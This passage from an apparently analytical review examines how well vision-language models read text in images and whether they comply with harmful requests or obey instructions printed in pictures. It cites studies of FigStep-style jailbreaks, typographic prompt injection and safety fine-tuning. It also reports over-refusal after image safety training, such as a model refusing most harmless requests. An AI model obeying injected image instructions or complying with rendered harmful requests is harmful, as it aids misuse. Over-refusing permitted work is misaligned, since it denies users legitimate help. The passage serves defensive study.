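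The distance kept falling over the legible sizes, although compliance did not rise. More than half of JinaCLIP's total drop (0.102 of 0.175) came between 10 and 28 pixels. So the strong published correlations mostly reflect the difference between text that models can barely read and text they can read. Qwen3-VL may be a partial exception. Its correlations stay at nearly −0.6 with both embedding models, which is consistent with a weak graded effect in a small model, but the noise between runs is large enough to hide such an effect or make one appear.

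Across the altered images, compliance also tended to fall as distance from the typed text grew. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.99, and one of the eight, for GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL-Embedding, just missed significance (p = 0.052). But heavily degraded and rotated images account for much of this pattern. JinaCLIP also placed moderately blurred text slightly further from the typed text than it did text rotated by 30 degrees, yet Mistral complied with 73.5% of the blurred prompts and 37.7% of the rotated ones. JinaCLIP placed noisy images closer to the typed text than clean ones, but no model complied with the noisy ones more often. The distance may still help flag images that a model probably cannot read, but it is a poor guide to which legible images a model will act on.

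### When clearer text lowers compliance

These results support a legibility threshold, but they don't show whether models comply at a constant rate with the text they can read above it. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, measured both transcription accuracy and compliance. They found that compliance was highest when text was degraded but still mostly legible, and lower when it was illegible or fully clear.

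A simple threshold does not predict that fall at full clarity. The share read is close to its maximum on clear images, so the fall must come from compliance given reading. A model may need to read a request only roughly to act on it, but more accurately to recognise that it is harmful. It would then comply most often when legibility is between those two levels. The authors favour a different explanation, that deciphering the text takes attention away from judging whether it is safe.

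The finding also seems to conflict with the blur results above, where no model complied more often with blurred text. The two studies differed in prompts, models and degrees of degradation, so Balakrishnan and colleagues could have missed a narrow peak in compliance between the conditions they tried. Claude may show such a peak, since its rate was highest at 10 pixels, the smallest size at which compliance had levelled off, but the difference from the other sizes is only a few points.

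Song and colleagues also tested a defence in which they instructed models to transcribe the image, assess whether the transcribed text was harmful, and only then answer. For one version of Qwen3-VL, compliance with the degraded images fell from about 67% to 4%. The instruction caused no false refusals on 300 harmless document tasks. The drop in compliance is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but the instruction asked for a safety check as well as a transcription, so the result does not isolate the effect of reading.

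### Weak and strong readers in 2024

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret, because models that differ in reading ability usually differ in safety training too. The most useful early comparison is *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 21 models from 2023 and early 2024, four of them proprietary. Many models of that period struggled to read more than a few words in an image.

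In one test, the researchers combined harmful requests with jailbreak wording. They put the request, the jailbreak wording, or both into an image, which gave 600 pairs of image and typed prompt. A trained classifier identified the compliant answers, and a phrase search then found the refusals.

When both parts were in the image, the models had a lot of text to read. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, two early open-weight models, almost never refused or complied. Gemini Pro, Qwen-VL-Plus, CogVLM and the LLaVA models complied more often, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to these models being better at reading text in images.

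The researchers then typed the harmful request and left only the jailbreak wording in the image. Compliance rose sharply in the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 and in mPLUG-Owl, another early open-weight model, presumably because they could now understand what the user wanted. But Qwen-VL-Plus and InternLM-XC2 refused more often once the harmful part was typed. The same change therefore supported two of the premises in different models. Models that were worse at reading text in images had failed to comply because they could not read the request, while better ones had not refused requests in images as reliably as typed ones.

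In a second test with less text, the researchers rendered 100 harmful requests as images of short phrases, without any jailbreak wording, and sent each with a brief typed instruction. The table shows results for a selection of the 21 models.

| Model | Complied | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| Otter | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 83% | 0% | 17% |
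| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini Pro | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Eleven of the 17 open-weight models refused no more than 2% of these requests, but their compliance rates ranged from 15% to 93%. Apart from the few refusals, their non-compliant responses were answers that missed the point. If those answers reflect a failure to read, the models complied with nearly all the requests they could read, and their compliance rates depended on how many they read, as the argument predicts. Some of those answers may have had other causes, since a model can read a phrase correctly and still answer something else.

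GPT-4V and Claude 3 read nearly all of the text but refused every request. Comparing InstructBLIP with LLaVA suggests that better reading makes a model easier to exploit, but comparing LLaVA with GPT-4V suggests the opposite.

Training can also change a model's reading and its refusals together. MiniGPT-4-L2 and mPLUG-Owl2 are both built on Llama 2. In a separate test of recognising risky objects in pictures, mPLUG-Owl2 was more accurate (91.3% against 75.1%). In the test that combined requests with jailbreak wording, mPLUG-Owl2 refused 14.5% of prompts and complied with 34.5%, while MiniGPT-4-L2 refused 79.5% and complied with 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that further training on images improved perception but damaged the refusals inherited from Llama 2. If they are right, mPLUG-Owl2 complied more often largely because it was more likely to comply with requests it had read, and comparing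 the two models would overstate the effect of better reading.

Across all 21 models and all the benchmark's topics, the general capability and trustworthiness rankings had a correlation of 0.60, so more capable models tended to be more trustworthy. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the trustworthiness ranking includes factual accuracy and other abilities that capability improves directly.

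### Ren and colleagues' conclusion and their results

Ren and colleagues come closest to claiming that reading skill protects a model. Of the four open-weight models they tested, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5 read text in images accurately, LLaVA-1.5 could not transcribe it, and Llama 3.2 Vision declined to. They infer from this that built-in reading ability "substantially strengthens a model's resistance" to attacks through images. They drew this inference before testing compliance, and their results on FigStep do not support it.

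| Model | Hard or soft refusal | Informative refusal | Did not follow the instruction | Complied | Complied, as a share of instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 18% | 22% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 30% | 2% | 48% | 49% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 52% | 24% | 2% | 22% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 10% | 2% | 84% | 4% | 25% |

The two models that read text well have compliance rates of 60% and 22%, and the other two have rates of 48% and 4%, so reading skill does not separate the models that comply often from those that rarely do. Llama's 4% rate comes almost entirely from the 84% of cases in which it did not follow the instruction. Without those cases, its compliance rate is 25%, slightly above InternVL's, but that figure is based on only about 16% of its answers.

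The 12-point difference between Qwen and LLaVA could easily be chance. Every percentage in these rows is a multiple of two, which suggests that each model answered 50 requests, so the difference would be about six requests. Counting informative refusals as compliance, since they give partial guidance, would narrow it to four points, with Qwen at 82%, LLaVA at 78%, InternVL at 46% and Llama at 6%. Qwen and InternVL both read well, but the difference between them is 38 points, or 36 with informative refusals included, which is too large to be chance.

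In their conclusion, Ren and colleagues instead describe Qwen and InternVL as still susceptible because of weak alignment between images and text, which fits the table better. Their earlier claim may rest partly on another of their four test sets, whose images had small pixel changes meant to weaken refusals. Qwen and InternVL complied with only 2% of those requests, compared with 19% for LLaVA and 9% for Llama. But those images did not test reading, and newer models may have resisted them for other reasons, including better safety training.

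LLaVA's results count against the first premise, since the model could not transcribe the text but still complied with 48% of the requests. Its harmful answers were also only slightly less specific and helpful than Qwen's, with average judge scores of 0.69 for LLaVA and 0.77 for Qwen. Transcription may require better reading than compliance does. As described earlier, LLaVA's internal features for such images contained several words from the request, which may be enough for it to answer on the right topic. LLaVA may also read better than the transcription test suggested, since Zhang and colleagues count the LLaVA family among the stronger readers in their set. The premise could still hold if "read" means "understood well enough to act on", but then a transcription score is the wrong way to measure it.

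Even on harmless tasks, a model's accuracy in transcribing images of text only weakly predicts its accuracy in answering questions shown as images. *Reading, Not Thinking* found that the correlation between transcription errors and accuracy on the questions was −0.28 when counting wrong characters and −0.24 when counting wrong words, so transcription errors accounted for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in accuracy.

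### No direct correlation across many models

A natural test of this argument would be to compare a few dozen models' scores on a benchmark for reading text in images, such as the widely used OCRBench, with their rates of compliance with harmful requests shown as images. No one appears to have published such a study. *MME-Safety* (2026) reports "capability-induced vulnerabilities" among 17 models, but the correlations it gives are between safety measures. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) studies text in images that redirects a model from its task. It found that smaller models read such text well but were less affected by it.

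The nearest substitute is a table by Song and colleagues that gives transcription accuracy and compliance for ten models, including GPT-4.1, two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Qwen3-VL. The share of characters transcribed correctly ranged from 78% to 98%, and compliance ranged from 33% to 95%. The correlation between the two, calculated from the table, is 0.47. This is in the direction the argument predicts, but it is not statistically significant with ten models.

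That modest correlation partly reflects how readily the models complied in general. Intern-S1, which complied most often with images (95.0%), also complied with 90.8% of the typed versions. The correlation drops to 0.14 when reading accuracy is compared with the compliance gap instead of the compliance rate on images. In these ten models, then, reading accuracy was almost unrelated to how much more often a model complied with an image than with typed text.

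The table was not designed for this purpose, however. It lists each model's transcription accuracy at the image quality where that model complied most, so the models did not all take the same reading test. A model might also decline to transcribe harmful text, which would lower its reading score even if it could read the text. A proper test would measure how well each model reads harmless text at a fixed image quality, and then measure its compliance with the same set of requests as typed text and as images.

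Models can vary widely in how often they refuse text that most of them can probably read. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that ten models, most of them released in 2024, refused between 22.5% and 99.5% of FigStep requests. Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters refused the least, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for the most. The answers that were not refusals include misunderstandings as well as compliance. But misreading alone could produce a 77-point spread only if some models read very poorly, and refusing less because of misreading would not make a model like Qwen2-VL safer.

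### Threshold or graded cause

The evidence suggests that better reading makes a model easier to exploit only up to a threshold. Within each of the four models that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested, compliance rose with legibility and then levelled off. Once the text was legible, the models still differed in how often they complied with requests they could read, and these differences were far larger than any further gain from better reading could produce.

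The formula also limits how far better reading can raise compliance. If a model reads 95% of rendered requests and keeps complying with the same share of those it reads, perfect reading would raise its overall compliance rate by at most a factor of 1/0.95, for example from 38% to 40%. In MMJailBench, the 16 models misread only about 4% of rendered requests. If they had complied with all of those, their average compliance rate on rendered instructions would have risen from 40.6% to about 44.7%, still below the 50.7% for typed ones.

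As a model gets better at reading text in images, its overall compliance rate rises gradually, even though its ability to read any one request may be close to all or nothing. Requests differ in length, type size and wording, so the model becomes able to read some before others. Early models like InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 would have followed this pattern. The effect is large only while the model can read a moderate share of the requests and rarely refuses those it reads.

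Those conditions held for many open-weight models in 2023 and early 2024. They hold much less often for current models given plain English text in an ordinary font. They may still hold for the languages mentioned earlier, which models read poorly in images and in which they rarely refuse harmful requests.

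## Why refusals learned on typed text may not apply to text in images

Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5 both read text in images accurately, so reading skill can't explain why Qwen complied with far more FigStep requests. Most other explanations involve how developers build these models.

### Where refusals can go missing

A typical open-weight vision-language model uses a new projector to connect an existing vision encoder to a language model already trained to refuse harmful typed requests. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the two training stages that usually follow. In pretraining, the model learns to caption pictures, and only the projector's weights change. In fine-tuning, it learns tasks such as answering questions about pictures, and the language model's weights usually change as well.

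Fine-tuning can weaken the language model's existing refusals. If neither training stage pairs harmful requests in images with refusals, the model never learns to refuse such requests when they appear in images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) write that vision-language models still typically inherit their safety from the language model and get little safety training on images.

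Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, measured how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. They sent the same typed requests, without images, to vision-language models and to the language models they were built on, and counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. Llama 2 complied with none of the plain harmful requests, but MiniGPT-v2, which uses Llama 2 as its language model, complied with 19%. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 complied with 6.5%, compared with 3.3% for its language model, Vicuna. On a second set of unsafe questions, LLaVA complied with 26.5% and Vicuna with 9.5%.

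Some of this is a general loss of caution, since LLaVA also answered more harmless questions that sound dangerous (91.2%, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna). Harmful material in the fine-tuning data accounts for a little more. A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data, but when Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, the share of unsafe questions it answered fell only to 22.5%. Fine-tuning on ordinary image tasks seems to weaken refusals even without harmful examples.

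The loss of refusals on typed requests is still small compared with the compliance seen on images. The same LLaVA model complied with 90.4% of FigStep requests, 84 points more than with the plain typed requests. FigStep uses different requests and rewords them, so this difference does not measure the effect of images alone, but it is too large for weakened refusals of typed requests to explain most of it.

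### Safety training with images

If the model never learned to refuse requests in images, training examples with images should help, and more typed examples should help little. Zong and colleagues tried both on LLaVA-1.5.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Plain typed requests | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.5% | 90.4% |
| After training on typed safety data | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| After training on VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% |

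Training on typed safety data eliminated the model's remaining compliance with plain typed requests but barely reduced its compliance with FigStep, which presents requests as images of text. In this model, at least, refusals learned on typed requests hardly transferred to requests in images.

VLGuard, Zong and colleagues' dataset, has about 3,000 instructions with answers, based on 2,000 images. The images include memes, advertisements and private photographs, but not FigStep's pictures of requests, so the refusals LLaVA learned from VLGuard carried over to a different kind of image. Many memes and advertisements contain written words, which may have helped with this.

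A model that had learned to refuse every picture of a written instruction would also score zero on FigStep. Over-refusal was a risk with this training. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on VLGuard alone, the share of harmless typed questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. Mixing in 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data raised the share to 80.8%.

VLGuard training reduced helpfulness more in some later models. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that InternVL2 8B became over-defensive and noticeably less helpful after the training, while LLaVA-1.5 kept its helpfulness. The paper credits LLaVA's result to the ordinary examples, which came from LLaVA's original data. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Rong and colleagues for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which refused 21% of a set of harmless requests before VLGuard training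 and 95% after it. A model that refuses this often would look very safe on almost any test of rendered requests.

Image safety training also had a weaker effect on a newer model. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, report that VLGuard training cut Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's compliance with harmful image inputs from 82.1% to 34.1%. Training on SPA-VL, a dataset that pairs better and worse answers, cut it only to 63.2%. Compliance with harmful videos rose from 65.6% to 72.8% after VLGuard and to 88.6% after SPA-VL, so the training on still images didn't carry over to video. The image figures average several kinds of input and are not specific to pictures of text.

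*Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL 8B to put higher-ranked instructions, such as a developer's, ahead of lower-ranked ones. On one set of harmful requests delivered through images, the share of answers with the judge's most harmful score fell from 13.2% to 4.4%. The share with either of the two most harmful scores fell from 57.2% to 24.4%.

On another set, the model had to reconstruct the request from the image before it could answer. It reconstructed 395 requests before training and 476 after. The share of these that received an answer with one of the two most harmful scores fell from 66% to 51%, but the number of such answers fell only from 261 to 243. The trained model refused a larger share of the requests it understood, but it also understood more requests, which offset most of the safety gain in the raw count.

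### Refusals inside the model

Some researchers have checked whether the internal pattern linked to refusing typed requests also appears when the input is an image. At each layer, a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Subtracting the average activation for requests the model answers from the average for requests it refuses gives the *refusal direction*. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

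D'Incà and colleagues extracted this direction from typed requests and amplified it while Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B captioned harmless and harmful pictures. In most layers, the models then refused harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, so part of the refusal mechanism for typed requests also responds to images.

The refusal direction separates harmful images from harmless ones poorly, though. Both kinds already lay well along it, and amplifying the signal at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of the harmless images. D'Incà and colleagues got a much better separation by first subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images, which removes whatever all images have in common. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in all 15 cases tested, the shift that images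 cause in a model's activations pointed partly along the refusal direction learned from typed text. The average cosine was 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A shift common to all images does not help a model tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

Guo and colleagues compared typed requests with the same requests presented in images and sound. They define *drift* as the average displacement between the two in the model's internal representations, excluding any part along the refusal direction. Drift was largest for image-only inputs. As drift increased, refused and answered harmful requests overlapped more along the refusal direction, and the model complied more often.

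They then subtracted some of the drift while the model was running, without retraining it. Compliance generally fell in all three models they tested. With a version that adjusts the correction to each input, compliance with harmful image inputs fell from 82.1% to 17.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and from 83.8% to 48.5% in Qwen3-Omni 30B. (Their method, ReGap, is unrelated to the REGAP training described below.) Because the correction adds nothing along the refusal direction, the extra refusals probably come from safety training the model already had.

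A correction could also lower compliance by making the model understand less. Strong corrections did hurt performance on harmless tasks, but mild ones sometimes improved it, so poorer understanding is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### The REGAP study

Yang and colleagues asked whether models that keep images and text further apart are also less safe. Their measure, the modality integration rate (MIR), works on the tokens inside the model. At each layer, they take the cloud of image tokens and the cloud of text tokens, rescale them and remove outliers, and calculate the Fréchet distance between the two, which depends on each cloud's average and spread. Then

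MIR = log (sum of the Fréchet distances over all layers)

A lower MIR means that the model represents images and text more alike. MIR is a looser measure than the representation distance defined for this subject because it compares image tokens in general with text tokens in general, not an image of text with the same text typed. It gives one number per model, computed over 100 pairs of pictures and prompts.

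Yang and colleagues say they tested five closely related open models, but they name only four: two versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. The paper's appendix also lists MIR values for two 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, but leaves out MiniGPT-4. To measure safety, the researchers gave the models 750 typed harmful prompts, each with a related photograph, and had a judge model count unsafe answers.

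Models with a larger MIR gave more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 for MIR measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 for MIR measured after pretraining. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, so the distance seems to arise during pretraining and persist through fine-tuning.

With five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and the two correlations with safety fall short of that. The models are also not independent, because each pair of LLaVA models of the same size shares a pretrained checkpoint, so the five models in the appendix have only three different pretraining values. The models differ in size and training data too, either of which could affect both MIR and refusals.

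The stronger part of the study is an experiment. Yang and colleagues changed pretraining so that it also penalises distance between image and text tokens:

total loss = captioning loss + α × average squared distance between image tokens and text tokens

The constant α keeps the two terms at a similar scale. This regularised pretraining, called REGAP, uses no safety data and applies only to the model's input layer. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, MIR after fine-tuning fell from 3.81 to 1.85.

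| Unsafe answers before and after REGAP | LLaVA-1.5 7B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|
| Typed harmful prompt with a related photograph | 68.3 → 52.0% | 47.2 → 36.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench, key phrase as an image | 30.4 → 25.9% | 26.6 → 24.7% |
| FigStep, whole request as an image | 59.0 → 58.8% | 46.9 → 35.1% |

Across the seven test sets, the average rate fell from 50.4% to 44.8% for LLaVA and from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V. LLaVA's largest drop in the table was on typed requests with a photograph, where the model reads the harmful words as ordinary tokens. On FigStep, LLaVA's rate did not change, although its image and text tokens were now much closer together.

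ShareGPT4V's 11.8-point drop on FigStep is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused more often or become worse at reading text in images. LLaVA's score on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, fell from 58.2 to 55.6 with REGAP. Yang and colleagues read ShareGPT4V's answers and found them reasonable, but they give no reading score for that model.

### Closeness can help both reading and refusal

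REGAP's correlation is across models and uses distances measured inside them. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead compared pictures of the same requests within each model, so their correlation, in which compliance rises as an image gets closer to its typed text, does not necessarily contradict REGAP's, although it seems to.

Both results could still hold if they measured the same distance. Closeness to typed text could raise the share of requests that a model reads, because the model recovers the words, and lower its compliance with those it reads, because the words reach the language model in a form that its refusals respond to. Here is an invented example:

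| Distance from typed text | Share read | Compliance with requests read | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Medium | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Small | 98% | 20% | 20% |

Closeness would seem to make a model easier to exploit if a researcher compared only the first two rows, but safer if they compared only the last two. This pattern would also produce the peak at partial legibility that Song and colleagues found.

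A model that refuses readily may not show the peak. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) report in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* that when hard-to-read images became easier for GPT-4o to read, the number it could not read fell from 35 to 10 out of 50, and refusals rose from 10 to 28.

To separate the two effects, researchers could train several copies of one model that differ only in how strongly pretraining pulls image and text tokens together. They would run the paired reading and compliance tests described earlier on each copy, counting misread requests separately. If closeness mainly helps reading, the misreading rate will fall as closeness increases, and the conditional compliance rate will stay about the same. If it mainly helps refusal, the conditional compliance rate will fall, while transcription accuracy and compliance with typed requests stay about the same.

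The two copies of LLaVA, with and without REGAP, are close to this design. Giving both copies the same requests as typed text and as images, along with a transcription test, would take much less compute than training them. Guo and colleagues' correction could serve the same purpose without training, if they also measured how well the model transcribes text as the correction gets stronger.

### Image processing

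Models also differ in how they prepare an image for the vision encoder. LLaVA-1.6 fits the image to a grid of square tiles, 336 pixels on a side, and adds a smaller copy of the whole image. Qwen2.5-VL resizes each image to keep its pixel count within set limits.

Lee and colleagues tested whether this step affects how much a model relies on text in images. Their models were good readers. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL3 8B and LLaVA-1.6 7B all transcribed rendered passages almost perfectly, with scores between 98.4 and 100 out of 100 for overlap with the original. Lee and colleagues gave models passages that contradicted what they already knew, either typed or as images, and recorded how often the answer followed the passage. The score is

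100 × (rate for images − rate for typed text) ÷ (rate for images + rate for typed text)

so a positive value means that the model follows images more.

Qwen scored 9.71 and LLaVA −34.92. When Lee and colleagues processed Qwen's images in LLaVA's style, without changing Qwen's weights, Qwen's score fell to −37.23, close to LLaVA's. The reverse swap moved LLaVA only to −30.91. Qwen's unmodified score was about six points lower, at 3.80, in the study's main experiment, so LLaVA's four-point shift may be noise, but Qwen's 47-point drop is not.

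The swap may have made the passages harder for Qwen to read. The transcription scores don't rule this out, because they come from models with their usual processing. The experiment also measured which evidence a model follows, not whether it refuses, and it isn't clear that the two are related. In the study's separate refusal test, compliance rose most for LLaVA-1.6 34B when requests were shown as images, although that model followed passages in images less often than typed ones.

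## Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Developers often release one model in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. A 7B model has 7 billion parameters. Larger models usually read text in images better and follow instructions more closely, and both could raise compliance with harmful requests shown as images. They may also recognise harm better, which would lower compliance.

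### What a fair test needs

Models of similar size can differ widely in how often they comply. In MMJailBench, four open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters complied with 20% (Qwen3-VL), 49% (InternVL3), 52% (Ministral 3) and 72% (GLM-4.1V) of the same requests. Comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

A fair comparison would use models from the same family and release that differ in parameter count but share a training recipe, including the safety training, vision encoder and image processing. It would also run the paired reading and compliance tests described earlier on each model. It would need at least three sizes, because two cannot distinguish a steady trend from a single jump.

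Outside researchers can seldom confirm that the smaller and larger models in a family had the same safety training. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), a study of typed jailbreaks, assumes they did because the same team released them in the same period. Compliance rose with size in every family it tested except Llama 3. The paper suggests that Llama 3 was an exception because its 70B version had more up-to-date safety data. If so, the assumption is wrong for Llama 3, which casts some doubt on whether size caused the rises in the other families.

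Even a fair test would measure several effects at once. The table shows what each would do alone as a model gets larger.

| What improves with size | Following harmless instructions in images | Compliance with typed harmful requests | Compliance with rendered harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Instruction-following | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Recognition of harm | No change | Falls | Falls, if it carries over to images |

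For example, if a larger model complies with fewer typed harmful requests than a smaller one but with just as many shown as images, it probably recognises harm better in typed text but not in images. The gap between its two compliance rates is then wider, even though it is no more compliant with images than the smaller model.

### The 7B and 13B pairs in FigStep

Gong and colleagues tested six models in 2023, including two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5 and the version of MiniGPT-4 that uses Vicuna as its language model. These two pairs come close to a fair test of the effect of size, because the models in each pair have the same type of vision encoder and connector, and their language models are the 7B and 13B sizes of the same Vicuna release.

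| Model | Typed | FigStep | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% | +26.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% | +42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% | +17.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% | +1.8 |

The larger model complied more often with FigStep in both pairs, but the rise in LLaVA was only 4.2 points, or 21 of the 500 questions. Compliance with typed requests fell by 12 points in LLaVA but rose by almost 33 in MiniGPT-4. As a result, the gap between FigStep and typed compliance widened with size in LLaVA and nearly closed in MiniGPT-4.

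The larger LLaVA model complied with fewer typed questions than the smaller one but with slightly more FigStep questions, which fits the case in which a larger model recognizes harm better only in typed text. The difference between the MiniGPT-4 models is probably due in part to comprehension. Gong and colleagues found that many of the 7B model's answers to FigStep were meaningless or invented, and concluded that it had not understood the instructions. Poor comprehension may also have lowered its compliance with typed questions.

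The choice of language model mattered about as much as its size. The 13B version of MiniGPT-4 complied with typed questions 38 percentage points more often than the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5. Gong and colleagues attribute the gap to LLaVA's newer and safer release of Vicuna. At 7B, the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 complied with fewer than half as many typed questions as the Vicuna version.

### Following instructions printed in a picture

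Cheng, Xiao and colleagues tested a larger set of model sizes in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (March 2025). They asked models simple questions about photographs, such as what object a photograph showed. A sentence printed on each photograph told the model to reply with a particular word instead, and they counted a success only if the reply matched that word exactly. Some of the words were unpleasant, but none of the replies could give anyone harmful help, so the test measures obedience to text in an image rather than refusal of harmful requests.

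The table shows how often each model obeyed the printed sentence, averaged over six target words.

| Family | Rate of obedience by size |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7B: 0%; 13B: 0%; 34B: 0%; 72B: 70% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 8B: 0%; 38B: 13%; 78B: 3% |
| Ovis2 | 8B: 17%; 16B: 43%; 34B: 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: 0%; 72B: 87% |

The largest LLaVA and Qwen models complied with the harmful requests most of the time, while the smaller ones almost never did. In InternVL and Ovis, the middle-sized models complied most often.

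The smaller models could usually output the printed instruction when Cheng and colleagues asked them to, so an inability to read does not explain their low obedience rates. For one target word, larger type raised obedience in Qwen 72B from 52% to about 90%, while Qwen 7B never went above 0.3%. The models seem to differ in how they respond to an instruction after reading it.

The larger models may follow instructions more closely wherever they appear. When the typed prompt also told the models to ignore text in the image, obedience to the printed instruction fell from 87% to 28% in Qwen 72B and from 70% to 19% in LLaVA 72B.

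The test has some weaknesses for comparing models by size. Its exact matching counts a model as disobedient if it puts the requested word in a full sentence, which smaller models may do more often. The LLaVA-1.6 models also differ in more than size. The 7B version uses Vicuna and the 72B version uses a Qwen language model, so the jump at 72B could come from that change.

Whether a model obeys also depends on what the instruction asks for. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested six models on images of documents with hidden instructions. Its Qwen model obeyed most of the instructions to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, but fewer than 12% of those to add something to the answer or change its format. Cheng and colleagues tested only replacement instructions, so their rates for the large Qwen model may overstate how readily it follows other instructions in images.

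The largest models did best on a related test. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to a handwritten note with an unrelated word on it, then asked models to choose between the object and the word. The note cut accuracy by 39 points in LLaVA-1.6 7B, 41 in the 13B version and 14 in the 34B version. For Gemma 3, the drops were 39 points at 4B, 47 at 12B and 16 at 27B. Yet Westerhoff and colleagues also found that larger language models improved the understanding of text in images.

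These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. A single word on a note is not an instruction, so a model that follows the typed question closely will name the object. If the note has a printed order, the model may follow that instead of the typed question. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the printed sentence with just the target word, the word had little effect on the models' answers.

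Lee and colleagues also compared two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.6 in their test of whether models follow a passage that contradicts what they know. Across two sets of questions, the larger model leaned more towards passages shown as images in five of six comparisons. The only large difference was on one set, where LLaVA's score rose from −34.2 at 7B to −9.8 at 34B. A negative score means the model follows typed passages more. The other differences were at most about five points, smaller than the six-point shift between two measurements of the same Qwen model.

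### Harmful requests at several sizes

For typed requests, the effect of capability depends on how openly harmful the request is. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found no clear relationship between model size alone and compliance. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, complied with fewer openly harmful requests but tended to comply more with jailbreaks that disguise the request in meaningful text. The paper attributes the lower compliance to better recognition of harm and the higher compliance to closer instruction-following.

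*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparisons of larger and smaller models on requests that involve images. It has 100,440 pairs of an image and a typed request, in ten languages. In about half of the pairs, the harm is in the typed request and the image is harmless. In the rest, the harm is mainly in the image, and a third of those images are pictures of text showing key phrases. The two halves use different requests, so subtracting one half's compliance rate from the other's does not give a compliance gap.

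The benchmark only partly separates the effect of model size from that of release. Its main averages pool the sizes in each Qwen release, so the fall in compliance from one release to the next does not show how size affects compliance. One published comparison is within a single release, Qwen2.5-VL, where the 3B model complied with 54.79% of the requests and the 7B model with 38.21%.

Shi and colleagues also report rates for two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Qwen3-VL 32B. The table compares each with the averages of the smaller models in the same release. The two larger models' rates for typed requests are calculated from their published rates for each language.

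| Release and size | All requests | Harm in the typed request | Key phrases in an image of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, average of 3B and 7B | 46.5% | 55.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 23.6% | 25.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, average of 2B, 4B and 8B | 31.3% | 33.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 27.0% | 30.6% | 18.6% |

In both releases, the larger model complied less often with both kinds of request. For Qwen2.5-VL, compliance fell as size increased, from 54.8% at 3B to 38.2% at 7B and 23.6% at 72B. The percentages for the two larger models are all consistent with a sample of about 3,000 pairs, so those models probably did not answer the whole benchmark. If the sample was representative, the differences of 24 and 13 points on images of text are still too large to be due to chance alone.

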